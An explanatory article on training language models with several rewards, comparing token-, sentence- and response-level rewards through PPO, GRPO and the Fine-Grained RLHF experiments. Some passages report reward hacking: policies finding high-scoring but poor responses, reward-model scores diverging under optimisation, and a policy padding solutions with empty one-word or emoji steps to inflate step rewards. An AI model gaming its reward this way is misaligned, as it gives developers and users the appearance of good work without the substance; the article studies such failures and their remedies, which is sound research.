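# Training language models on several rewards at once: token-level and sentence-level rewards compared

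## How a language model is trained on several rewards

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then usually on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable.

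A single score often can't capture all the qualities developers want in a response. Someone who asks a medical question wants an answer that is relevant, factually right and not too long, but an extra caveat can make the answer both more accurate and longer. Developers can use a separate reward for each quality and give each reward an objective weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. They also choose each reward's granularity, the size of the piece of text that receives its own score, which can be the whole response, a sentence, a shorter segment or one token. Relevance might have one score per response while accuracy has one per sentence, and the training algorithm has to combine both into a single adjustment for every token. Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether finer scores improve training and whether changing a weight changes the model's behaviour by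 a matching amount.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning deals with states, actions and rewards. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The first state is the prompt $x$. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, which is appended to $s_t$ to form $s_{t+1}$. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The language model is the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which gives every possible next token a probability, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

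The environment here is simpler than a robot's because the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. The reward is the difficult part, because the whole response $y$ usually gets one score $R(x,y)$, which arrives with the last token $T$, so $r_T = R(x,y)$ and $r_t = 0$ for every earlier token. The algorithm then has to determine which tokens in a response of, say, 300 were responsible for that score. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, attribute this credit assignment problem to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. Scores at the end of each sentence or reasoning step shorten the delay, provided that something can produce them reliably.

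### Reward models and verifiers

For qualities that people have to judge, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second trained network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a number. Its training data are comparisons. In the recipe that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out, a language model writes four to nine responses to one prompt, human labellers rank them, and the developers break the ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, then links scores to preferences. It puts the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $r_\phi$ is the reward model. Training minimises the loss

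$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and the spread of its scores depends on the comparisons it was trained on. When two reward models are combined, a weight of 0.5 on each does not give them equal influence if one model's scores range from −5 to 5 and the other's from −0.5 to 0.5.

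A developer could also train a single reward model on data that covers several qualities. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic trained preference models on comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A model trained on only one of the two sets did worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both sets learned both, and larger models handled the mixture better. Two conflicting goals therefore don't strictly require separate rewards. However, a developer can't reweight the goals after training a merged reward model, because the data mixture has already fixed the trade-off between them.

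Some properties of a response can be checked without human judgement. A verifier is a program that checks one such property and returns a reward. It might check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on two verifier rewards, one for accuracy and one for the required format. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers chose not to use neural reward models because a policy under heavy training tends to find responses that score well without being good. The later DeepSeek-R1 added a reward for keeping to one language and, in a last stage, reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training on several rewards is thus common, even where developers do not describe it as a problem with multiple objectives.

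### From several rewards to one number

With $K$ rewards, every step yields a reward vector $\mathbf{r}_t = (r_t^1, \dots, r_t^K)$. Since an algorithm needs to know which of two responses is better overall, most methods collapse the vector by linear scalarisation, a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_t^k .$$

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the weights as positive numbers that add up to 1 and explains why a weighted sum is convenient. Because expectation is linear, weighting each reward when it arrives gives the same result as weighting the average totals of all the rewards. Any standard algorithm for a single reward can therefore solve the problem.

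Wu and colleagues write the sum so that every reward can have its own granularity. Reward model $k$ cuts the response into $L_k$ segments, and its score for segment $j$ goes to the last token of that segment, at position $T_j^k$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Setting $L_k = 1$ gives one score for the whole response, and setting $L_k$ to the number of tokens gives one score per token. Because the formula sums these scores, a response with ten sentences scoring 0.3 each gets 3.0 from a sentence-level reward, while a reward for the whole response is counted only once, regardless of length. Two rewards with equal weights but different granularity can therefore contribute very unequally to the total, and a reward that is positive for most sentences also favours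 writing more of them.

The last term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.61, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that token is 0.16. The KL penalty guards against relying too heavily on the rewards. In the Anthropic work, as Wang and colleagues report it, researchers split the preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised policies against the first while tracking the scores from the second. The two sets of scores were similar early on but diverged at high rewards, where the first model's scores kept rising for responses that the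 second no longer scored as highly. In a sum of several rewards, the KL penalty is in effect one more objective, with $\beta$ as its weight. It is a token-level objective even when every other score is given at the end of the response.

### The Pareto front, and what a weight can reach

Suppose that three trained models have the following average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity |
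|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Model B beats C on both qualities, so nobody who cares only about these two would pick C. A and B are each better at one quality, so neither beats the other on both. They make up the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

If further training moves C to 0.60 on accuracy and 0.50 on brevity, neither A nor B beats it on both any longer, so C joins the front. But C never has the highest weighted sum. With a weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on brevity, A scores $0.3 + 0.6w$, B scores $0.8 - 0.4w$ and C scores $0.5 + 0.1w$. B scores highest for every $w$ below 0.5 and A for every $w$ above it. At 0.5 they tie at 0.60, while C scores 0.55. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 therefore changes the choice only once, from B to A at 0.5.

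*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) analyzes this gap formally. With deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal choices. With stochastic policies, the attainable scores form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two attainable scores is also attainable, because a policy can mix the choices that produce them. In the example, using A for 40% of prompts and B for 60% gives 0.60 on both counts, which beats C. Language models are stochastic, so the theory supports using a weighted sum. But the theory concerns average scores, and a user who gets one long, careful answer and one short, sloppy one is not served as if both were medium. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the two cases: balancing the objectives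 over many journeys to work requires a different method from balancing them within each journey.

They also warn that outcomes may respond to weights non-linearly, so an engineer who wants a power system to produce twice as much power cannot simply double the reward for it. Engineers usually train, check the result, adjust the weights and train again until the result is acceptable, but this doesn't show what else was possible. They cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used one combined reward and got acceptable behaviour. The second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies than the first had reported. Repeating this process takes a lot of computation for language models, since each new set of weights requires another training run. This is one reason to build models that take the weights as an input. Setting weights in advance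 also means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

### The policy gradient and PPO

Once there is a single reward per token, the algorithm has to change the policy. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which to move the parameters as

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

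The gradient term points in the direction that makes token $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much more reward that token leads to than the policy's average choice in that state. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Using the raw total reward instead would also be correct on average, but far noisier. If all rewards lie between 8 and 10, for example, every sampled token is pushed upwards, and only the small differences between pushes show which tokens were better. Subtracting an expected reward removes the part that all the pushes share, without biasing the estimate.

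Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, gets the expected value from a second network, the value model $V(s)$. This network estimates, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy, now under the name $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, writes a batch of responses, and the reward models and the KL penalty give the reward of each token.
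2. The value model estimates the expected reward at every position, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each token.
3. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, improving the policy on a clipped objective and the value model on its squared prediction error.
4. The improved policy writes the next batch.

Step 2 uses generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues had proposed in 2015. Its building block is the surprise at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$: the reward just received plus the new expectation, minus the old expectation. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with later ones counting less:

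$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} .$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks delayed rewards, and researchers often set it to 1 for language models. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward actually received minus the value model's prediction. This estimate is noisy but does not depend on an accurate value model. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the value model's one-step prediction error, which is much less noisy but biased whenever the value model is wrong.

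A single reward at the end of a response can give each token a different advantage. Suppose a three-token response receives a reward of 0.4 at the end, and the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 after it and 0.3 after the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the surprises are +0.2, −0.4 and +0.1. At $\lambda = 0$ these are the advantages, and only the second token's is negative. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1, so the first token is now slightly discouraged, even though the predicted reward rose after it.

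The clipped objective in step 3 limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases once it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: when an update has pushed a good token's probability down by mistake, the gradient can still bring it back. In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues found an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. A KL penalty on the size of the update reached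 0.74 at best. Those were small networks controlling joints, and PPO's standing with language models rests on later practice. There it is costly, since the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model all have to sit in memory together, and each extra reward model adds to the load.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value model. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and where only the last token carries a reward, training it to be accurate at every position is hard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by comparison instead. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response gets its reward $R_i$, and the advantage is the distance from the group's mean in units of its standard deviation:

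$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ of response } i.$$

If one of four responses solves a problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens of any false start, and every token of the other three gets −0.58. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. If all four succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal about the task. Because the advantages depend on comparing responses to the same prompt, developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. When $R_i$ is itself a sum of several rewards, the normalisation causes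 problems that algorithms such as GDPO are designed to fix.

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping in the policy update, but it subtracts the KL penalty from the objective instead of mixing it into the rewards, so the penalty is not normalised with them. Wang and colleagues list OLMo 3, an open language model from 2025, and Mistral's Magistral among the GRPO-based projects that dropped the KL penalty.

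GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so these results show that GRPO works but not whether PPO would have done as well.

*DeepSeekMath* also tests a variant with finer rewards, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this variant did better on two benchmarks than the version with one score per response. This is early evidence for finer rewards, but it covers only one quality, correctness in mathematics, where steps have fairly clear boundaries.

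### Reward, advantage and update

In such an algorithm, "token-level" can describe the reward, the advantage or the update. The reward is token-level if each token gets its own score, instead of one score covering a longer piece of text. The advantage is token-level if it can differ from token to token and isn't the same across the whole response. The update is token-level if the algorithm computes and clips the probability ratio for each token rather than once for the response. The table shows the combinations.

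| Method | Reward | Advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score at the end | response | token | token |
| PPO, a score after each sentence | sentence | token | token |
| Standard GRPO | response | response | token |
| GRPO, a score after each reasoning step | step | step | token |
| GRPO with one ratio per response | response | response | response |

Under PPO, every token has its own advantage whether rewards are given per token or per response. With a single score at the end of the response, the differences between tokens come from the value model's estimates and the small KL penalties. With token-level rewards, they come partly from measured scores. How much token-level rewards add therefore depends on how accurate the value model's estimates are. Standard GRPO compares whole responses within a group and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a developer who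 scores every token and then adds the scores up into one $R_i$ loses the token-level detail.

Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group, so a token in a 50-token response carries four times the weight of one in a 200-token response. A long bad response is therefore penalized less per token than a short bad one. OLMo 3 removes this bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch. Without this change, researchers testing a length reward can mistake the effect of the averaging for the effect of the reward.

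Papers use different names for the same kind of reward. Many call one score per response a "sentence-level reward", which is misleading unless the response is a single sentence. Others call it "sequence-level", as do Wu and colleagues, who reserve "sentence-level" for actual sentences. It is also called a "bandit" reward, after problems with one choice and one payoff, because it treats the entire response as a single action. In the sections below, a response-level reward is one score for the whole response, whatever name the original paper uses. A sentence-level reward is a separate score for each sentence, a segment-level reward is one for each stretch longer than a token and usually shorter than a sentence, and a token-level reward is one for each token.

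## Fine-Grained RLHF: separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

The formula that adds up rewards of different granularity comes from Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators for an ordinary reward model pick the better of two answers, which is hard when the answers are long. If one answer gives a wrong date and the other leaves out half of what the reader needed, careful annotators can reasonably disagree, and neither choice identifies which words were at fault. Wu and colleagues instead asked annotators to mark the errors, and trained a separate reward model for each type of error. This was an early attempt to combine several reward models with rewards given partway through the response, and other researchers have since reused its data and reward models.

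Fine-Grained RLHF tests its method on two tasks. The first, on toxic language, uses a single reward and comes close to varying only the reward's granularity. The second, on question answering, uses three rewards and changes several things at once.

### Marking errors instead of choosing answers

For the second test, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-FEEDBACK from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One question asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year, so a good answer names both. The model receives a question with some Wikipedia passages and writes a response. Human-written responses average about 65 words. They fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model from 2019, on human answers to 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions. The fine-tuned model answered the rest, and 15 crowd workers, chosen from about 70 who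 took a qualifying test, annotated its answers.

Workers looked for three types of error. Relevance errors are irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent pieces of text. Factual errors are statements that the passages contradict or do not support. Completeness errors apply to the answer as a whole, when it omits useful information from the passages. Workers checked for factual errors only where they had found no relevance error, so a clause that was both false and irrelevant counted as a relevance error. Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked spans, and 75% of the answers were incomplete.

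Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 examples. The two rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) had a relevance error in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether a response was complete in 85%. The researchers therefore gave relevance one reward per sub-sentence, factuality one per sentence and completeness one per response. These percentages include agreement by chance. Two workers who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. The low agreement on exact words is still a practical argument against token-level rewards from human annotators, because labels that fine would largely reflect where each worker happened to start and stop highlighting.

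Workers took about six minutes per question either to mark and correct errors in one answer or to compare four answers in six pairs. The researchers paid about $1.65 per question for either task. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Workers also had a human-written answer for reference. Wu and colleagues supplied it to keep the comparison with supervised training fair, and they say the method shouldn't need it in practice.

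### Three reward models

All the reward models start from Longformer-base, a small network from 2020 that processes long texts but does not generate them. For relevance and factuality, the input contains a separator before each segment of the answer, and the network classifies whether the segment that follows has an error. The reward is +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The factuality model's input includes the Wikipedia passages, but the relevance model's does not.

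The researchers trained the completeness model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 6,821 pairs of answers sampled from the language model. They used the workers' corrected answers to decide which answer in each pair was more complete. A program matched each sub-sentence of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, which gave a list of the passage sentences that a complete answer draws on. It made the same kind of list for each of four sampled answers. In a pair of sampled answers, the one whose list overlapped more with the corrected answer's list counted as more complete.

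| Reward model | Text it scores | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | response | any number | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference | response | any number | 57.2% of pairs |

The last row is the baseline, an ordinary reward model trained on 14,981 human comparisons. Its 57.2% is poor, since random guessing would get half the pairs right. Wu and colleagues take the gap between this and the completeness model's 70.9% as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific type of error. That is plausible, but the completeness model had to match labels that a program produced by a fixed rule, while the preference model had to match human choices, which are inconsistent. For comparison with the factuality model's 77.8%, always answering "no error"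 would have scored 68% on that model's training data, because 68% of the sentences there had no error.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which trained T5 models on QA-FEEDBACK with reward models of varying accuracy, argues that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. The increase in accuracy from 57.2% to 70.9% is therefore a possible but not certain cause of Fine-Grained RLHF's gains.

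### Which token receives what

The main experiments use weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. As in the general formula, each weighted score goes to the last token of its segment, which is a sub-sentence for relevance, a sentence for factuality and the whole response for completeness. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and it is made of iron. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 world's fair." The date is wrong (the tower opened in 1889), and the remark about iron is irrelevant. If the completeness model gives the whole answer a score of 0.4, the rewards before the KL penalty are as follows.

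| Token that receives the reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma after "1899" | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| full stop after "iron" | −0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.8 |
| full stop after "fair" | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.12 | +0.92 |
| Whole answer | +0.3 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.42 |

Every other token receives only its KL penalty. If the developer instead added up the rewards and gave the total at the end, the last full stop would receive +0.42 and the other two punctuation marks would receive nothing.

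The total is the same, so without discounting the same answers are best under both schemes. The schemes differ in the information that reaches each token. A token can only influence rewards that come after it, so its advantage depends on the reward still to come. With rewards inside the answer, the reward still to come is 0.42 for the tokens up to "1899", 0.12 for the clause about iron and 0.92 for the last sentence. With one reward at the end, it is 0.42 for every token. Rewards inside the answer show directly that the last sentence went better than the clause about iron. They do not show that "1899" was the false word, because the factuality penalty arrives at the end of the sentence and applies equally to all its tokens.

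The distance between a token and its reward also affects the choice of $\lambda$, the PPO setting that controls how much later prediction errors count toward a token's advantage. The researchers searched for the best value separately for each method, and in both tests it was 0.99 with one reward at the end and 0.95 with rewards inside the response. At 0.99, a prediction error 50 tokens later keeps 61% of its weight, but at 0.95 it keeps only 8%. The lower setting, which is less noisy, probably works with rewards inside the response because less of the important information comes late.

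### Detoxification: one reward, two granularities

In the detoxification test, GPT-2 large writes continuations of up to 48 tokens for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to provoke offensive text. The reward comes from Perspective, an online service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The response-level reward is 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence-level version, Perspective rates the text after every sentence, and the reward is the drop in toxicity since the previous rating. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1 after the first sentence and to 0.6 after the second, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty. The sentence-level rewards add up to the response-level reward, apart from a constant, so both versions reward the same outcome.

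| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| DExperts, which steers the model as it writes | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the worst rating among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, with lower values suggesting more fluent text. Sentence-level rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111 from the starting model, almost twice the 0.062 that the response-level reward achieved, with a much smaller loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training. However, the sentence-level version has to query Perspective several times per continuation.

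This is a fairly clean test of granularity, but the researchers tuned each version separately, so the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty also differed: it was 0.3 with one reward per response and 0.1 with one per sentence. They report that a higher $\beta$ lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so part of the toxicity gap may come from $\beta$. It can't explain the whole result, though. If that pattern holds, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 in the response-level version would have reduced its toxicity but raised its perplexity, which was already the worse of the two. Perspective also provided both the training reward and the final toxicity measurement, so the test does not show that human readers would notice as large a difference.

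### Question answering: better results, several possible causes

For question answering, Wu and colleagues trained the fine-tuned T5-large with their three rewards and compared it with the same model trained on the overall-preference reward. Crowd workers judged the answers to 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer factual and relevance errors than preference training. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in 71%. Overall, workers preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and preference training in 24.5%, with ties in 45%.

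The overall result, 61 wins and 49 losses on 200 questions, is weak evidence. If each decided case were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. For the completeness result, 39 wins to 19, the figure is only about 1%. The method still did no worse on overall quality, which is notable because the baseline was trained on exactly that judgement.

The factuality model accepted 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after Fine-Grained RLHF. The relevance model accepted 51.3% of sub-sentences before reinforcement learning, 48.2% after preference training and 51.3% after Fine-Grained RLHF, so the relevance reward prevented a decline but brought no improvement. These scores are biased towards Fine-Grained RLHF because the same models supplied its training rewards.

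The comparison does not show that finer granularity caused the gains. Fine-Grained RLHF gives rewards within the response, but it also uses three reward models instead of the baseline's one, and those models were trained on marked errors instead of comparisons. Any of these differences could explain the results. In *FoRAG*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between how finely a text is evaluated and how finely the reward model assigns rewards. A developer could have annotators judge every sentence and still give the policy one reward at the end. Wu and colleagues did not test this on QA-FEEDBACK by adding up the same three rewards on the last token, either in the main paper or in the appendices.

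Huang, Hu and colleagues ran this comparison on a related task in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). They trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions and cite the passages it used. The model received one reward for covering the correct answer, one per sentence for whether the cited passages supported that sentence, and one per citation for whether it was needed. Each reward had a weight of 0.2. One PPO run gave each reward at the end of the response, sentence or citation it scored, while the other gave the sum of the same rewards at the last token of the response.

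| Test set and measure | Sum on the last token | Rewards inside the response |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, correct answers covered | 34.33 | 35.99 |
| ASQA, sentences supported | 75.77 | 76.30 |
| ASQA, citations useful | 70.12 | 72.38 |
| ELI5, correct claims covered | 11.52 | 11.60 |
| ELI5, sentences supported | 51.77 | 51.29 |
| ELI5, citations useful | 49.32 | 51.09 |

On a third dataset, QAMPARI, rewards given within the response did better on all four measures, by between 0.15 and 2.37 points. Across all ten measures, they did better on nine, with an average gain of about one point. With the number and type of rewards held constant, granularity helped fairly consistently but not by much. This suggests that a good part of the advantage on QA-FEEDBACK may have come from better and more specific rewards, though the two tasks are too different to show exactly how much.

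### What changing a weight did

To test how much the reward weights control a model's behaviour, Wu and colleagues trained three models with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, while keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
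| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

A higher relevance weight gave more relevant answers, while a lower one gave longer, more complete and more factual answers. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the relevance reward discourages background information from the passages. At a lower weight, the model copies more from them, and copied text is usually true. Equal reductions in the weight had unequal effects. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 added about 24 tokens and raised completeness by 0.37, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 added 11 tokens and raised completeness by 0.10.

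In one example, asked when France joined the American Revolutionary War on the colonists' side, all three models began with the same three sentences, taken from a passage. The model with a weight of 0.4 stopped there. The model with 0.3 added a fourth sentence about Britain declaring war on France, and the model with 0.2 extended that sentence with the names of two treaties. Here the weight mostly determined how much of the passages the model copied before it stopped. In 24 of the 30 examples the researchers examined, the answers followed the expected pattern, shorter and more relevant at the highest weight and more complete and factual at the lowest.

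Three settings of one weight show that behaviour can change, but they are too few to predict what a new setting would do. The researchers searched over relevance and completeness weights between 0 and 0.5 to find their main setting, but they report detailed results for only these three. Training took about 15 hours per setting on two A100 graphics processors.

The models, T5-large and GPT-2 large, also date from 2019 and have fewer than a billion parameters, so a current model might respond differently to the same reward weights. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models, because reward models trained on T5-large's output might not generalise to them. Researchers still use QA-FEEDBACK and its three rewards to test trade-offs between objectives, for example in *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025).

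### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues removed each reward model in turn, which amounts to setting its weight to zero. They measured the results on the development set, a separate group of questions, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
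| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Removing any one of the three rewards lowered the corresponding score, so the policy was learning from all of them. Without the factuality reward, the model was less factual than before reinforcement learning. It tended to answer without consulting the passages, and it made things up. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank off Italy in 2012, it answered $2 billion. In the passages, about $2 billion was the total cost of the disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

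Removing the relevance reward had the largest effect. Answers grew to 179 tokens on average, close to the limit of 200, and the model copied long stretches of the passages. Its answer about the *Costa Concordia* stated the total cost twice.

The rewards also conflict during training. When all three were used, relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness did the reverse. Factuality rose throughout. Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall, which often trade off against each other, because an answer that includes more of the important information usually includes more irrelevant material too.

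### Do rewards per sentence favour longer answers?

On their project page, Wu and colleagues say that the relevance model favours short answers and the completeness model favours long ones. The factuality reward should also favour long answers, because the formula sums it over sentences and most sentences earn a positive score, but they do not report this effect.

If the factuality model accepts an extra sentence with probability $p$, that sentence adds $0.5 \times (2p - 1)$ to the expected total, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. At the 81.6% acceptance rate on the test set, an average sentence adds about +0.32. An answer with four true sentences and one false one therefore gets +1.5 from factuality, more than the +1.0 for an answer with only two sentences, both true.

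The relevance reward counteracts this. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences earns +0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight, so its net reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. This matches the direction of the weight test, where lower relevance weights gave longer answers, but not how much the length changed at each step. The KL penalty also limits large changes in length.

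The ablation is consistent with this reading. Removing the completeness reward, which supposedly favours length, shortened answers by only 8 tokens, while removing the factuality reward shortened them by 24. Without the relevance reward, nothing penalised repetition, and a repeated true sentence would still receive +0.5. But the researchers' explanation, that the factuality reward leads the model to draw on the passages, would also account for longer answers, so both effects may contribute.

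Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *ALaRM*. When they trained T5-large on QA-FEEDBACK with Wu and colleagues' factuality reward alone, its answers averaged 116.8 tokens, compared with 87.8 when they used a single response-level reward from a general preference model. The answers from the factuality run were a third longer and had a slightly higher share of factual sentences (75.2%, compared with 73.6%). The two runs used different reward models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of summing rewards over sentences. A cleaner test would compare training on the sum of the factuality rewards with training on their average.

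The effect can be extreme in mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for every reasoning step as well as a reward for the right answer. Their reward model scored each step between 0 and 1, so even worthless steps added to the total. The policy learned to add huge numbers of short, empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One solution received a total reward of 146. Accuracy ended up lower than with the reward for the right answer alone. Wu and colleagues' rewards are less exposed to this problem because they penalize bad sentences, but both methods still reward harmless filler.

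Gao and colleagues tested two remedies, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. A normal step then scores zero and a bad one scores below zero, so adding steps can't raise the total. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so repeating a step gains nothing. The toxicity reward has a similar safeguard, since a sentence that leaves the toxicity rating unchanged gets a reward of zero.

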